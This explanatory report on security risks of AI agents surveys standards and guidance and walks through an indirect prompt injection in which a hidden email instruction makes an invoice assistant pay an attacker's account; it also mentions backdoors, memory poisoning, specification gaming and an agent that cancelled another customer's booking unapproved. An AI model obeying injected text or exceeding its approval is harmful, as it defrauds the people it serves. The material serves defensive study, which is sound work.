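# Security risks specific to AI agents, prompts and datasets: what the standards cover and what they leave open

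## How an AI agent works, and what prompts and datasets do in it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans steps and carries them out through software tools, with little human intervention. A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. If someone asks a chatbot how to pay an invoice, it returns instructions for a person to follow, whereas an agent with the right tools can make the payment. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction between most language models in use, which are passive, and agents, which keep memory, plan over many steps and act on outside systems.

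*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools. A tool is a function or service that the agent can call, such as sending mail or querying a database. A prompt is the input that directs the model's response. In an agent, the prompt includes text that the system fetches by itself. Most of the security problems start with this fetched text, because text from a stranger can lead to an action by the company.

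### The agent loop

Suppose a company gives its accounts department an assistant that reads the department's e-mail, looks up invoices and can start payments. An employee asks it to pay this week's invoice from Hartmann, a supplier. Roughly the following happens.

1. The scaffolding assembles a block of text. It begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer or the company wrote in advance, and continues with descriptions of the available tools and any saved notes.
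2. The scaffolding adds the employee's request and sends everything to the model. All the text that the model has before it at this point is its context window.
3. The model returns text. Here the text is a tool call: the name of the mail-search tool and the search term "Hartmann".
4. The scaffolding parses that text and runs the search. The model has no connection to the mailbox. An ordinary program holds the password.
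5. The search result, say the full text of three e-mails, goes into the context window behind everything already there.
6. The model receives the longer text and produces its next output, perhaps an invoice lookup, and after another round a payment call.
7. When an output contains no further tool call, the scaffolding shows it to the employee as the answer.

The model only produces text, and the scaffolding carries out actions based on that text, so a company can use ordinary code to check payments between steps 3 and 4. But whatever came in at step 5 normally stays in the context window for later steps, so an e-mail that the assistant fetched at the start can influence the payment it makes at the end.

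The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a nearly identical system, a procurement agent with broad access to e-mail, contracts and financial systems. In its scenario, an attacker compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's rights and approves payments without setting off an alert.

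### Where text gets in, and who controls it

The employee's request is a small part of what the invoice assistant's model receives, which includes more items than most buyers of such a system would guess.

| What enters | In the example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whatever shaped the model before the company bought access | The model's developer and, indirectly, everyone whose text the developer collected |
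| System prompt | "Never pay more than €5,000 without approval" | The assistant's vendor, sometimes the company |
| Instruction files | A guide to the month-end closing | Whoever wrote the file, often a third party |
| Tool descriptions | The text that explains what the payment tool does | The tool's maker |
| Agent memory (notes the agent writes in one task and reads back in later ones) | "Hartmann changed banks in March" | The agent, on the strength of whatever it had read; often the user too |
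| User request | "Pay the Hartmann invoice" | The employee |
| E-mails and attachments | The invoice and its covering letter | Anyone who knows the address |
| Invoice records | Supplier name, free-text description | The supplier, through the staff or software that enter the record |
| Retrieval store (a searchable collection of documents from which the system copies passages into the context window) | Payment policy, old contracts | Everyone who can add a document |
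| Other tool results | Confirmations and error messages from the payment service | The operator of that service |

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol in which whoever runs the server provides the tool descriptions.

These texts also enter the context window at different times. Users typically cannot change the vendor's system prompt, according to *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026), a study of agent software, though some products allow it through configuration files. Memory files load automatically at the start of every session. A "skill", a packaged instruction file for one kind of task, loads in stages: the agent first gets only its name and a short description, then the full text once the model selects the skill. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) puts the description at about 100 tokens (a token is a word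 or a fragment of one) and the full text at under 5,000. An administrator who inspects the context window may therefore see none of the instructions that the agent loads later.

### What there is to protect

Security engineers sort harm into three kinds. *Confidentiality* means that only people entitled to information can access it; the assistant breaches it by forwarding Hartmann's bank details to an outsider. *Integrity* means that records and actions are correct and that only authorised people change them; a payment to the wrong account violates it. *Availability* means that the system works when people need it; an attacker can damage it, for instance, with input that keeps the agent calling tools until its computing budget runs out.

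A trust boundary is the line where material passes from a party without authority to a component that has some. In a web shop, it runs between the customer's browser and the shop's server, and programmers know to check whatever crosses it. An email to the invoice assistant crosses two such boundaries. At the first, the mail server checks it for malware, but an email that simply asks for a payment to a new account contains none, so it gets through. At the second, the scaffolding copies the email into the context window, which also holds the company's own instructions, and there may be no check.

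### Code, data and the single stream

The American telephone network had the same problem in the 1960s, as Schneier (2024) describes in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*. It carried its control signals on the same line as the voices, so a caller who played a 2,600 Hz tone into a pay phone could make calls without paying. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the weakness remained until a new signalling system in the 1980s moved control to a separate channel that callers' tones could not reach.

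Databases have a similar problem, called SQL injection after the query language SQL. If a program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, a visitor can type a fragment of command language and the database will execute it. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program first sends the database a fixed command with a gap, such as "find all invoices where the supplier is ___", and then sends the visitor's input separately. The command's structure is already set when the input arrives, so nothing the visitor types can alter it. Processors offer a comparable safeguard by letting the operating system mark regions of memory as not executable.

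A language model receives the system prompt, the request, the e-mails and its own earlier output as one sequence of tokens. Developers insert markers that label each stretch as system text, user text, the model's own text or a tool result. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that each label is supposed to carry a degree of authority. The system prompt should take priority over the user, and the model may use tool results as information but should never follow instructions in them. However, the labels are also tokens in the same sequence, and only its training makes the model respect them. Ye and colleagues found that models judge where a passage comes from largely by its style, even when the label indicates a different source.

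Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, turned the missing separation into a quantity. They treat a model as a function g with two inputs, an instruction and some data. Take a task s, a piece of data d and a short extra request x (the "probe"), and put the probe first with the data, then with the instruction. The separation score is the average difference between the two results:

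sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here D measures how much two output distributions differ, and E is the average over many triples of task, data and probe. A model that joins its two inputs into one text scores zero because it gets the same text both times, while one that never follows instructions in the data slot scores high.

The formula cannot be computed for real models, so Zverev and colleagues use a score based on counting answers to probes. In one test item, the task is to identify the sentiment of a product report, and the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called. They count the probe as answered if the output contains the word "murder". Out of the probes a model answers in the instruction slot, the score is the share it ignores in the data slot. None of the models they tested separated instructions from data well. Those models are now old, but the definition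 is still useful because it requires neither an attacker nor a harmful request.

Their opening example has no attacker either. They told a model to act as an e-mail client, ignore any requests inside the e-mails, and summarise a message. The message was from a colleague who invited the recipient to a team event and asked for prompt confirmation. The model sent the confirmation.

Planting such a sentence on purpose is called prompt injection, an attack in which the model treats text in its input as an instruction. Chhabra and colleagues distinguish direct injection, where the attacker is the user, from indirect injection, where the attacker is whoever supplies the material that the agent fetches. For the invoice assistant, an indirect attacker could be anyone with an e-mail account.

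In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C doubts that language models can have an equivalent of the parameterised query, which keeps instructions separate from data in databases. He argues that a model predicts the next token from the text so far, and that existing defences try to impose a distinction between instruction and data that the underlying technology lacks. Schneier adds that mixing the two is much of what makes these models useful, though he expects that a researcher will some day separate them. Neither offers a proof, and both are writing about current designs.

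Perfectly separating instructions from data would not fully protect the invoice assistant, because it has to use an invoice's contents to determine how much to pay, to whom and by when. A false account number is not an instruction, so an assistant that treats the invoice strictly as data will still send the money to the wrong account unless something else checks the number.

### Four kinds of prompt dataset

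A prompt dataset is a stored collection of prompts. The term covers four rather different things.

**Templates and instruction files** go into the context window while the agent works. One example is a skill, which *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes as a folder with one required text file containing a name, a description and free-form instructions. The folder may also contain scripts that the instructions tell the agent to run. *SkillGuard* (2026) argues that much of what controls an agent is now in portable text files like these, whereas earlier software would have kept it in program code.

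**Conversation logs** record the model's inputs and outputs. David C advises developers to log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly the model's full input and output. The invoice assistant's log would then contain copies of supplier e-mails, bank details and whatever the staff typed, so the log would need to be secured too.

**Instruction sets for fine-tuning** (further training that adapts a finished model) pair requests with the answers a developer wants. The company might collect several thousand old invoice queries with the correct response to each and train the assistant on them. Training on these prompts changes the model, and deleting the instruction set afterwards does not undo the change.

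**Test prompts** measure how a model behaves. Zverev and colleagues published their set of 9,160 items, each with a task, some data, a probe and the tell-tale word. They wrote the 30 underlying tasks by hand, expanded them with GPT-4, and intend the set for evaluation, not training. Tampering with a test set can make a weak agent look safe, though it doesn't change the agent itself.

A file can move between these groups. If a company fine-tunes its assistant on last year's logs, those logs become training data, including any injected instructions they contain.

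The official vocabulary only partly covers this. The September 2025 draft of ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), a European security baseline published that December, defines a prompt as input that directs or guides a model's response, and a system prompt as predefined input that guides its behaviour. One of the draft's thirteen principles covers documenting data, models and prompts, but its list of terms has no entry for a stored collection of prompts. It defines data poisoning as introducing malicious data into *training* datasets, which excludes a note planted in an agent's memory, although Chhabra and colleagues, like many researchers, call that poisoning too.

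### Three sources of risk

In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on agent security. It limited the request to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. The invoice assistant qualifies because it can start payments; a chatbot that only answered questions about invoices would not. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, names three sources of risk that arise when model output drives software:

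- **Adversarial input.** The model meets data that somebody has prepared against it, as when a fake supplier hides an instruction in an invoice.
- **Insecure models.** The fault is in the model before the first e-mail arrives, for example because an attacker poisoned its training data. It might contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase in a payment reference.
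- **Harmful action without adversarial input.** Nobody has attacked anything, and the agent still does damage. NIST's example is specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its goal and defeats the purpose. An assistant with orders to bring the number of unpaid invoices to zero might pay the disputed ones too.

The formal notice in the Federal Register groups the risks slightly differently. It puts poisoning with prompt injection under adversarial attacks, and its second group consists of models with intentionally placed backdoors. The announcement's grouping is more useful to a company trying to find a fault, because it separates a bad input from a bad model.

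Real cases of the third kind can be mundane. In August, Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. It made reservations further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the agent could not reverse. Daniel's e-mail also belongs in this group because his request was innocent, although prompt injection exploits the same mechanism. The three sources differ in how the trouble begins, but the same weakness in the model can contribute to more than one of them.

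### What agents share with other software

NIST sets aside risks that agents share with other programs, such as flaws in authentication (checking that a user or program is who it claims to be) and in memory management. Memory here means the computer's working memory, not the notes an agent keeps.

The groups can be told apart by imagining a fixed program in place of the model and checking whether the weakness remains. A payment service that accepts a stolen password would accept it from either, so that weakness is general, whereas a sentence in an e-mail can redirect a payment only when a model is there to act on it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list the general precautions as prerequisites for deploying an agent: strong authentication, encryption, credentials that expire with the job, checks on suppliers' components and a rehearsed incident plan. They want organisations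 to handle AI security within their existing security programmes rather than as a separate discipline.

Those who answered NIST's request for information mostly took a similar view. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats, and that established principles still apply but need adapting. The respondents were volunteers, and NIST had asked them directly which threats were unique to agents, so their agreement is weak evidence that the threats are new.

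*Least privilege*, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs, is decades older than language models. Many ordinary programs violate it without consequence because their code never uses the extra access. In an agent, the model chooses the next action based on the text it is given, so whoever wrote that text may be able to use any tool the agent has. David C therefore advises developers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

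## The standards and guidance documents, and what force each has

David C's advice is voluntary, as is most of what official bodies have written about the security of AI agents. A company that buys the invoice assistant can choose among more than a dozen documents from standards bodies, security agencies and volunteer groups. Several only describe attacks. An auditor can check a company against a few, and one, the European Union's AI Act, is a law that provides for fines.

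### What each kind of document can do

A *threat taxonomy* names, defines and groups attacks. The assistant's vendor and its customer can use one to agree on what "indirect prompt injection" covers, and a tester can use it to report which attacks a test included. A taxonomy contains no requirements, so nobody can comply with it.

A *control catalogue* lists safeguards, called controls, such as restricting access rights or keeping a log. An organisation picks the controls that suit its systems. The general catalogues are older than AI agents, so their users have to work out what "restrict access rights" means for a program whose next step depends on an e-mail. A *control overlay* is a selection of controls from a general catalogue, adapted to one kind of system, which leaves users less to work out.

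A *management-system standard* covers how an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects mistakes. An auditor who certifies a company against such a standard has examined its procedures. The certificate is not evidence that anyone has tried to trick the assistant into paying a false invoice.

*Baseline requirements* set a minimum for the system and for the people who build and run it. In standards from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, and ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a company that ignores a "should" can still claim conformity. Under the testing principle in ETSI's baseline for AI, developers *shall* put the systems they release through a security assessment and *should* use independent testers, so a vendor that tests its own assistant meets the requirement.

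A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the European Commission has requested to support a particular law. Once the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it meets the parts of the law the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to show that it meets the law.

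The remaining documents are voluntary guidance, even the long, detailed ones written by governments.

### Three collections of attacks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation known for its ranking of weaknesses in web software, maintains two lists of ten security risks. The 2025 edition of its list for applications built on language models puts prompt injection first. It also includes data and model poisoning, leaks of the system prompt, and "excessive agency", meaning more functions, permissions or autonomy than the job needs. The list for agentic applications dates from December 2025. Its first entry is goal hijacking, where an attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve, and later entries cover tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, and poisoned memory. Each entry gives example scenarios and countermeasures. The rankings rest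 largely on the contributors' judgement, so they don't reliably show how often each kind of incident occurs.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base that describes attacks from the attacker's side. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional intrusions. *Tactics* are the attacker's intermediate aims, such as gaining a foothold or getting data out, and *techniques* are ways of achieving them. Case studies list techniques in the order an attacker or a research team used them. For the invoice assistant, an attack might start with a crafted e-mail, continue with an instruction in the context window and end with a call to the payment tool. MITRE keeps revising ATLAS and has added techniques against agents, including poisoning an agent's context.

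NIST published its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2e2025, in March 2025. It treats predictive systems, which forecast or classify, separately from generative ones. Within each half, it groups attacks by the attacker's goal: disrupting the service, corrupting the output, extracting private information or, for generative models, misusing the model for purposes its owner forbids. The generative half covers prompt injection and has a short part on agents. Every attack has an identifier, so other NIST documents can link a safeguard to the attack it is meant to stop.

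### The ETSI and ISO standards

ETSI's baseline, EN 304 223, began as a code of practice for the cyber security of AI that the UK government published in January 2025. ETSI turned it into a technical specification that spring and then into a European standard, published in December 2025 and announced in January 2026. The standard's thirteen principles cover five phases of a system's life cycle: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. For example, tracking and protecting assets falls under development, and monitoring the system's behaviour falls under maintenance.

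The provisions under each principle apply to particular roles. In the invoice example, the vendor is the *developer*, the company is the *system operator*, and whoever controls the use of the invoice records is a *data custodian*. This division helps in a dispute because it assigns a duty to one party, whereas a general call for secure AI would let each party blame the other. None of the thirteen principles is specific to agents, so an operator has to apply general AI rules to a program that can move money.

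A European standard has more standing than most guidance because national standards bodies must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Companies can still ignore it unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. ETSI covers assessment in a separate specification, TS 104 216.

ISO/IEC 27090:2026 came out on 14 October 2026. Work on it began in 2022, when few companies had a language model that could call tools. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it jointly as part of the 27000 family on information security. It explains what threats specific to AI systems can do to an organisation and how to detect and reduce them. Because it is guidance, an auditor cannot certify anyone against it. A company certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the family's management-system standard, can use 27090 to add AI threats to the risk assessment that 27001 requires.

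Companies can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, and an annex lists 38 controls covering areas such as data, suppliers and effects on people. A company may leave out a control if it records its reasons. Security is one of many concerns in the standard, which does not require a particular level of security. A company could document that its AI assistant has broad authority to make payments, judge the risk acceptable, and keep its certificate.

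### Guidance from governments

NIST has two similarly named frameworks. The Risk Management Framework, SP 800-37, is a process for managing security and privacy risk in any information system. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, covers trustworthiness more broadly, including safety, fairness and transparency, and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST says organisations can use the two concurrently because the security of an AI system depends heavily on the infrastructure it runs on. The AI framework is voluntary, as is its July 2024 supplement, which applies it to generative models and discusses prompt injection and data poisoning.

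SP 800-218A, also from July 2024, is for developers of models and the systems around them. It extends NIST's general practices for secure software development to AI. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it identifies the model artefacts that are critical for security and good practices for protecting them. Such artefacts include training data and model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. The customer of the invoice assistant doesn't train a model, so it cannot carry out these practices, but it can ask which ones the vendor follows.

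NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) adds AI guidelines to the outcomes that many security departments already work towards under NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0. NIST issued it in December 2025 as an initial preliminary draft, which precedes the initial public draft.

Unlike these documents, the guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published in May 2026 deals with agents from the first page. It sorts the risks into five categories and gives over 100 recommendations. The agencies that issued it advise five countries on national cyber defence, so a security manager can cite it to a sceptical board, but it creates no legal duty in any of those countries.

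Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January. The framework has four parts: assessing and limiting risks before deployment, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly. It covers more than security and goes into less technical detail. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain responsible under ordinary law for what their agents do.

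In February 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, a programme of work that imposes no requirements. It supports industry-led standards and American participation in international standards bodies, encourages open protocols for agents, and funds or conducts research on agent security and identity. NIST's related work on identity has produced ten design principles for agent identity systems, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reported in October.

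### "Super intelligence" in American documents

Searches for American guidance now need two terms. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the new term includes the existing statutory definition of AI, and that documents issued earlier keep their wording. In a federal document from October 2026, the invoice assistant is therefore an SI agent, a label that does not imply greater capability.

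The order also calls for draft legislation with a new definition. Mondaq warns that if Congress adopts one, the American term could diverge from the terms used in international standards and state laws. For now, the change is mostly a nuisance. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for instance, has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Under that name, it joined the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in writing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents with highly capable agents.

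### NIST's overlays for SP 800-53

The American project that could matter most to a company with an AI agent is unfinished. It builds on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, which has more than a thousand entries, counting the "enhancements" that strengthen basic controls. US federal agencies have to use the catalogue, and many companies choose to. A companion document, SP 800-53B, selects baseline sets of controls from it for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact.

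On 14 August 2025, NIST (2025) announced a concept paper for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), a series of overlays that would adapt the catalogue to AI. The paper proposed five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, a single agent, several agents working together, and controls for AI developers. NIST distinguishes the multi-agent case by the coordination between agents. The invoice assistant is a single-agent case.

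The project was based on the idea that organisations need little that is wholly new. In *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) expected the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for any software. Organisations that already use SP 800-53 would also have staff who know how to assess them. Respondents to NIST's request for information on agents generally held a similar view, but it remains unclear whether the existing controls will be sufficient.

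Their presentation includes a worked example on model poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model to plant a backdoor, introduce bias or make it perform worse. They describe the example as notional. It proceeds in four steps:

1. Choose the use case, here a company that uses generative AI internally.
2. Assess which risks are particular to it. The candidates include prompt injection, data extraction and several forms of poisoning.
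3. Match the chosen risk to controls and adapt them. For model poisoning, Pillitteri and Vassilev list eleven, among them least privilege, control over configuration changes, integrity checks on software, validation of input, and supply-chain controls.
4. Compare the list with what the organisation has in place. A company may check the integrity of its software every night and never have included the model file.

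A buyer would probably gain most from the last step. Companies often have a documented control that doesn't cover the new system, and the buyer can find that omission through this kind of comparison without special knowledge of language models.

In January 2026 the plan became more specific. NIST (2026), an annotated outline for a workshop, sets out a series of reports in this order of release:

- IR 8605, overview and methodology
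- IR 8605A, using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- IR 8605B, adapting and using generative AI
- IR 8605C, security controls for AI developers
- IR 8605D, single agents and multi-agent systems

The agent use cases were originally third and fourth of five, but they now share one volume, which is scheduled last. NIST planned to finalise the whole series in 2027, "pending available resources", and to revise earlier drafts in light of later ones.

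In the outline, NIST maps the attacks in its taxonomy, AI 100-2e2025, to controls in SP 800-53, identifies the controls it assumes an organisation already has, and tailors controls to the use case. The assumed controls are those in the baseline for moderate-impact systems, which is a lot to assume of a small firm that has just bought an invoice assistant. NIST asked reviewers about this assumption and intends to revisit it.

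It is hard to judge from the samples how much NIST will tailor the controls. The outline marks eleven controls with the kind of change each would receive. All eleven get additional discussion, one also gets a recommended parameter value, and none gets a different requirement. The entry for least privilege, for example, applies the rule to models and data pipelines as well as to users and services. Adding only discussion is sensible for predictive AI, where a wrong output may only appear as a score on a screen, but it may be too little for agents. NIST did invite proposals for controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

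Starting from a list of attacks also has a drawback, because the resulting mapping has no obvious row for an assistant that pays disputed invoices when told to clear the backlog. IR 8605D could cover this kind of harm, but the method alone won't identify it.

The schedule has slipped. NIST says it first aimed to release a public draft of one use case early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the first two drafts, IR 8605 and IR 8605A, to the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended in June 2026. On 20 October 2026 NIST updated the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The main change was renaming COSAiS to COSIS, in line with the executive order. The page still has only the concept paper and the January outline for predictive AI, with no drafts of the agent overlay or the volumes due before it. Since agents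 come last in the series, a final agent overlay in 2027 looks optimistic.

Even when finished, the overlays will not be binding by themselves. NIST says organisations "are not required to use" them and may adopt as many or as few of their suggestions as they like. Federal agencies will therefore have to follow the catalogue, but not the overlays' explanation of how to apply it to agents. Pillitteri and Vassilev note that any interested group may write an overlay, so an association of accounting-software vendors, for example, could produce one for payment agents without NIST.

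### The European Union's AI Act

The main security duty in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is in Article 15, which applies only to high-risk systems. These are AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems used in listed sensitive areas, including recruitment, individual credit scoring, education and law enforcement. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so the invoice assistant as described falls outside Article 15. If the company also used the assistant to rank job applicants, Article 15 would normally apply, and the company might take on the legal duties of a provider because it had changed the system's purpose.

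A high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. On cybersecurity, the article requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It then names what the technical measures must address, where appropriate:

- data poisoning, the manipulation of the training data set
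- model poisoning, the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples or model evasion, inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

This list does not include prompt injection. A lawyer could count it among inputs designed to make the model err, although legislators probably had in mind inputs such as an image altered so that a classifier misreads it. The general sentence on third parties is a firmer basis for covering prompt injection, since someone who hides an instruction in an application letter is trying to alter the system's output. That sentence would also cover a false note planted in an agent's memory, which falls outside the article's definition of data poisoning because the note is not training data.

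A different paragraph covers harm that occurs without an attacker. It requires providers to make high-risk systems as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. That wording could apply to an agent that misreads a harmless e-mail, but it doesn't specify how much resilience is enough.

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply this detail. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's standards organisations, for standards to support the Act. The one on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, is still a draft, so it gives no presumption of conformity. ETSI's EN 304 223 is finished, but it gives no presumption either, because ETSI did not write it in response to that request. A provider can use it as evidence of careful work, but must still argue point by point that the work satisfies Article 15.

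The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules partly because the standards were late. The rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed areas and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). After those dates, a provider that fails to meet its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

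One other part of the Act affects agents indirectly. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. If the invoice assistant runs on such a model, the model's provider must protect it against threats such as theft, but this duty does not cover the mailbox and payment tool that the assistant's vendor has connected.

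### The documents side by side

The table gives the position in early December 2026. "Data" in the last column covers training data and other datasets.

| Document | Body and date | Status | Binding force | Agents, prompts, data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | ETSI, December 2025 | Published | Voluntary, with "shall" provisions | Prompts and data named; no principle on agents |
| ISO/IEC 27090:2026 | ISO and IEC, October 2026 | Published | Guidance | Scope is AI systems in general |
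| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, December 2023 | Published | Voluntary; certification possible | Data has its own controls; agents and prompts do not |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, January 2023 | Published | Voluntary | Data named; prompts in the 2024 supplement |
| AI 100-2e2025 | NIST, March 2025 | Published | None; a taxonomy | All three named |
| SP 800-218A | NIST, July 2024 | Published | Voluntary | Prompts and training data named |
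| SP 800-53 | NIST, fifth revision 2020 | Published, with later updates | Compulsory for US federal agencies | General controls for any system |
| IR 8605D, the agent overlay | NIST, planned for 2027 | No draft on the project page | Optional | Agents are its subject |
| Careful adoption of agentic AI services | Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | Published | Guidance | Agents are its subject |
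| Top 10 for language-model applications | OWASP, 2025 edition | Published | None | Prompts and data named; agents under "excessive agency" |
| Top 10 for agentic applications | OWASP, December 2025 | Published | None | Agents are its subject; memory poisoning named |
| ATLAS | MITRE, continually revised | Published | None | All three named |
| Framework for Agentic AI | Singapore, January 2026 | Published | Voluntary | Agents are its subject |
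| AI Act, Article 15 | European Union, 2024 | In force; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Law, with fines | Training data named; agents and prompts not |
| prEN 18282 | CEN and CENELEC | Draft | None until final and cited by the Commission | Intended for high-risk AI systems |

The documents written about agents have no legal force, and the article of the EU AI Act that can lead to a fine mentions neither agents nor prompts. This is partly because the EU adopted the Act in 2024, before agents with payment tools were common in offices, whereas volunteers and security agencies can publish guidance within months.

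### How a voluntary document comes to bind

Supervisors can give weight to guidance without passing a law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which oversees national banks in the United States, has issued a framework for its examiners to evaluate how banks use AI. It covers agents and lists payments among the relevant activities. Its headings include human control, vendor risk, testing and cybersecurity, and it proposes a way to sort systems into risk tiers. A national bank that owned the invoice assistant should expect an examiner to ask who can stop a payment and what the vendor has tested.

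For most other companies, these documents usually become binding through a contract. A buyer can require in its purchase terms that the vendor meet every "shall" provision in EN 304 223 that applies to developers. The vendor is then in breach if it releases a version without a security assessment. Federal contracts can similarly make SP 800-53 controls compulsory for a private supplier.

How much a contract clause requires depends on the document it cites. "The vendor complies with the OWASP list" means very little, because the list contains risks and suggestions but no pass mark. A buyer concerned about goal hijacking would do better to specify the test, the number of attempts and the acceptable result, and to state separately which payments the assistant may start without a person's approval.

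## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in what an agent reads

The invoice assistant reads e-mail from anyone who knows its address, so an outsider who wants the company's money can write to it. If the model treats part of that e-mail as an instruction, the outsider has carried out an indirect prompt injection. According to NIST's *AI 100-2e2025* (2025), the weakness arises because generative models "combine the data and instruction channels", which lets whoever controls the data influence what the system does. The problem is older than most agents, and in July 2023 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) called it an intrinsic vulnerability of language models built into applications in its warning *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023).

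### An injected payment, step by step

Suppose an attacker knows that the company buys from Hartmann. He e-mails the accounts department about Hartmann's latest invoice and includes an instruction, worded like a routine accounting procedure, for whoever processes the invoice to send the payment to a different bank account. He can write the instruction in white text on a white background so that no employee notices it.

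1. The mail server finds no malware and delivers the message, which may then sit in the mailbox for days.
2. An employee asks the assistant to pay this week's Hartmann invoice.
3. The model returns a search call. The scaffolding finds three e-mails, including the attacker's, and copies them all into the context window.
4. The model produces its next output from everything in the window. If it treats the attacker's passage as part of the job, the output is a payment call with the right supplier, the right amount and the wrong account.
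5. The scaffolding passes the call on. It is well formed and the assistant is allowed to make payments, so the payment service accepts it.
6. The assistant tells the employee that it has paid the invoice.

The attacker never logged in, and the employee's request was proper. If the company's only payment limit is a sentence in the system prompt, that limit is just text in the same context window as the attacker's passage, and the attacker can claim an exception to it there. A limit in the payment service's code would still apply.

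Criminals have deceived human clerks with letters like this for years, but an AI assistant can also be misled by text that a clerk would not see on the screen. An attacker can buy the same assistant, test wordings on his own copy, and send the one that works to every company that uses the product.

NIST describes other possible results besides redirected payments. An e-mail could disable an assistant's search tool by saying that the assistant is not permitted to use it. It could direct the model to a second document that contains the real instructions. It could make an e-mail assistant send copies of the message to everyone in the address book, so that the injection spreads like a worm. An agent that saves what it reads to memory can also carry the instruction into later tasks.

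### The conditions for harm

An injection does harm only if the system passes text from untrusted people to the model, has access to private data or the power to act, and has a channel through which data or money can leave.

Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) describes three properties that together expose an agent to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens this to cover agents that make lasting changes. It advises developers that, unless a person supervises the agent, it should have no more than two of these properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to make lasting changes or communicate externally.

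The invoice assistant has all three. Its payment tool lets it both act and communicate externally, so hiding private data from it would not prevent the theft in the example. Cutting off its access to the mailbox would prevent the theft, but then the assistant could not find most invoices. The least disruptive change is probably to have it prepare payments for a person to approve. This keeps most of the time savings, but it only works if the person checks the account number before approving.

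Companies often overlook the channels through which an assistant can leak data. An assistant that cannot send e-mail may still have one, as the best-documented attack on a commercial product shows.

### EchoLeak

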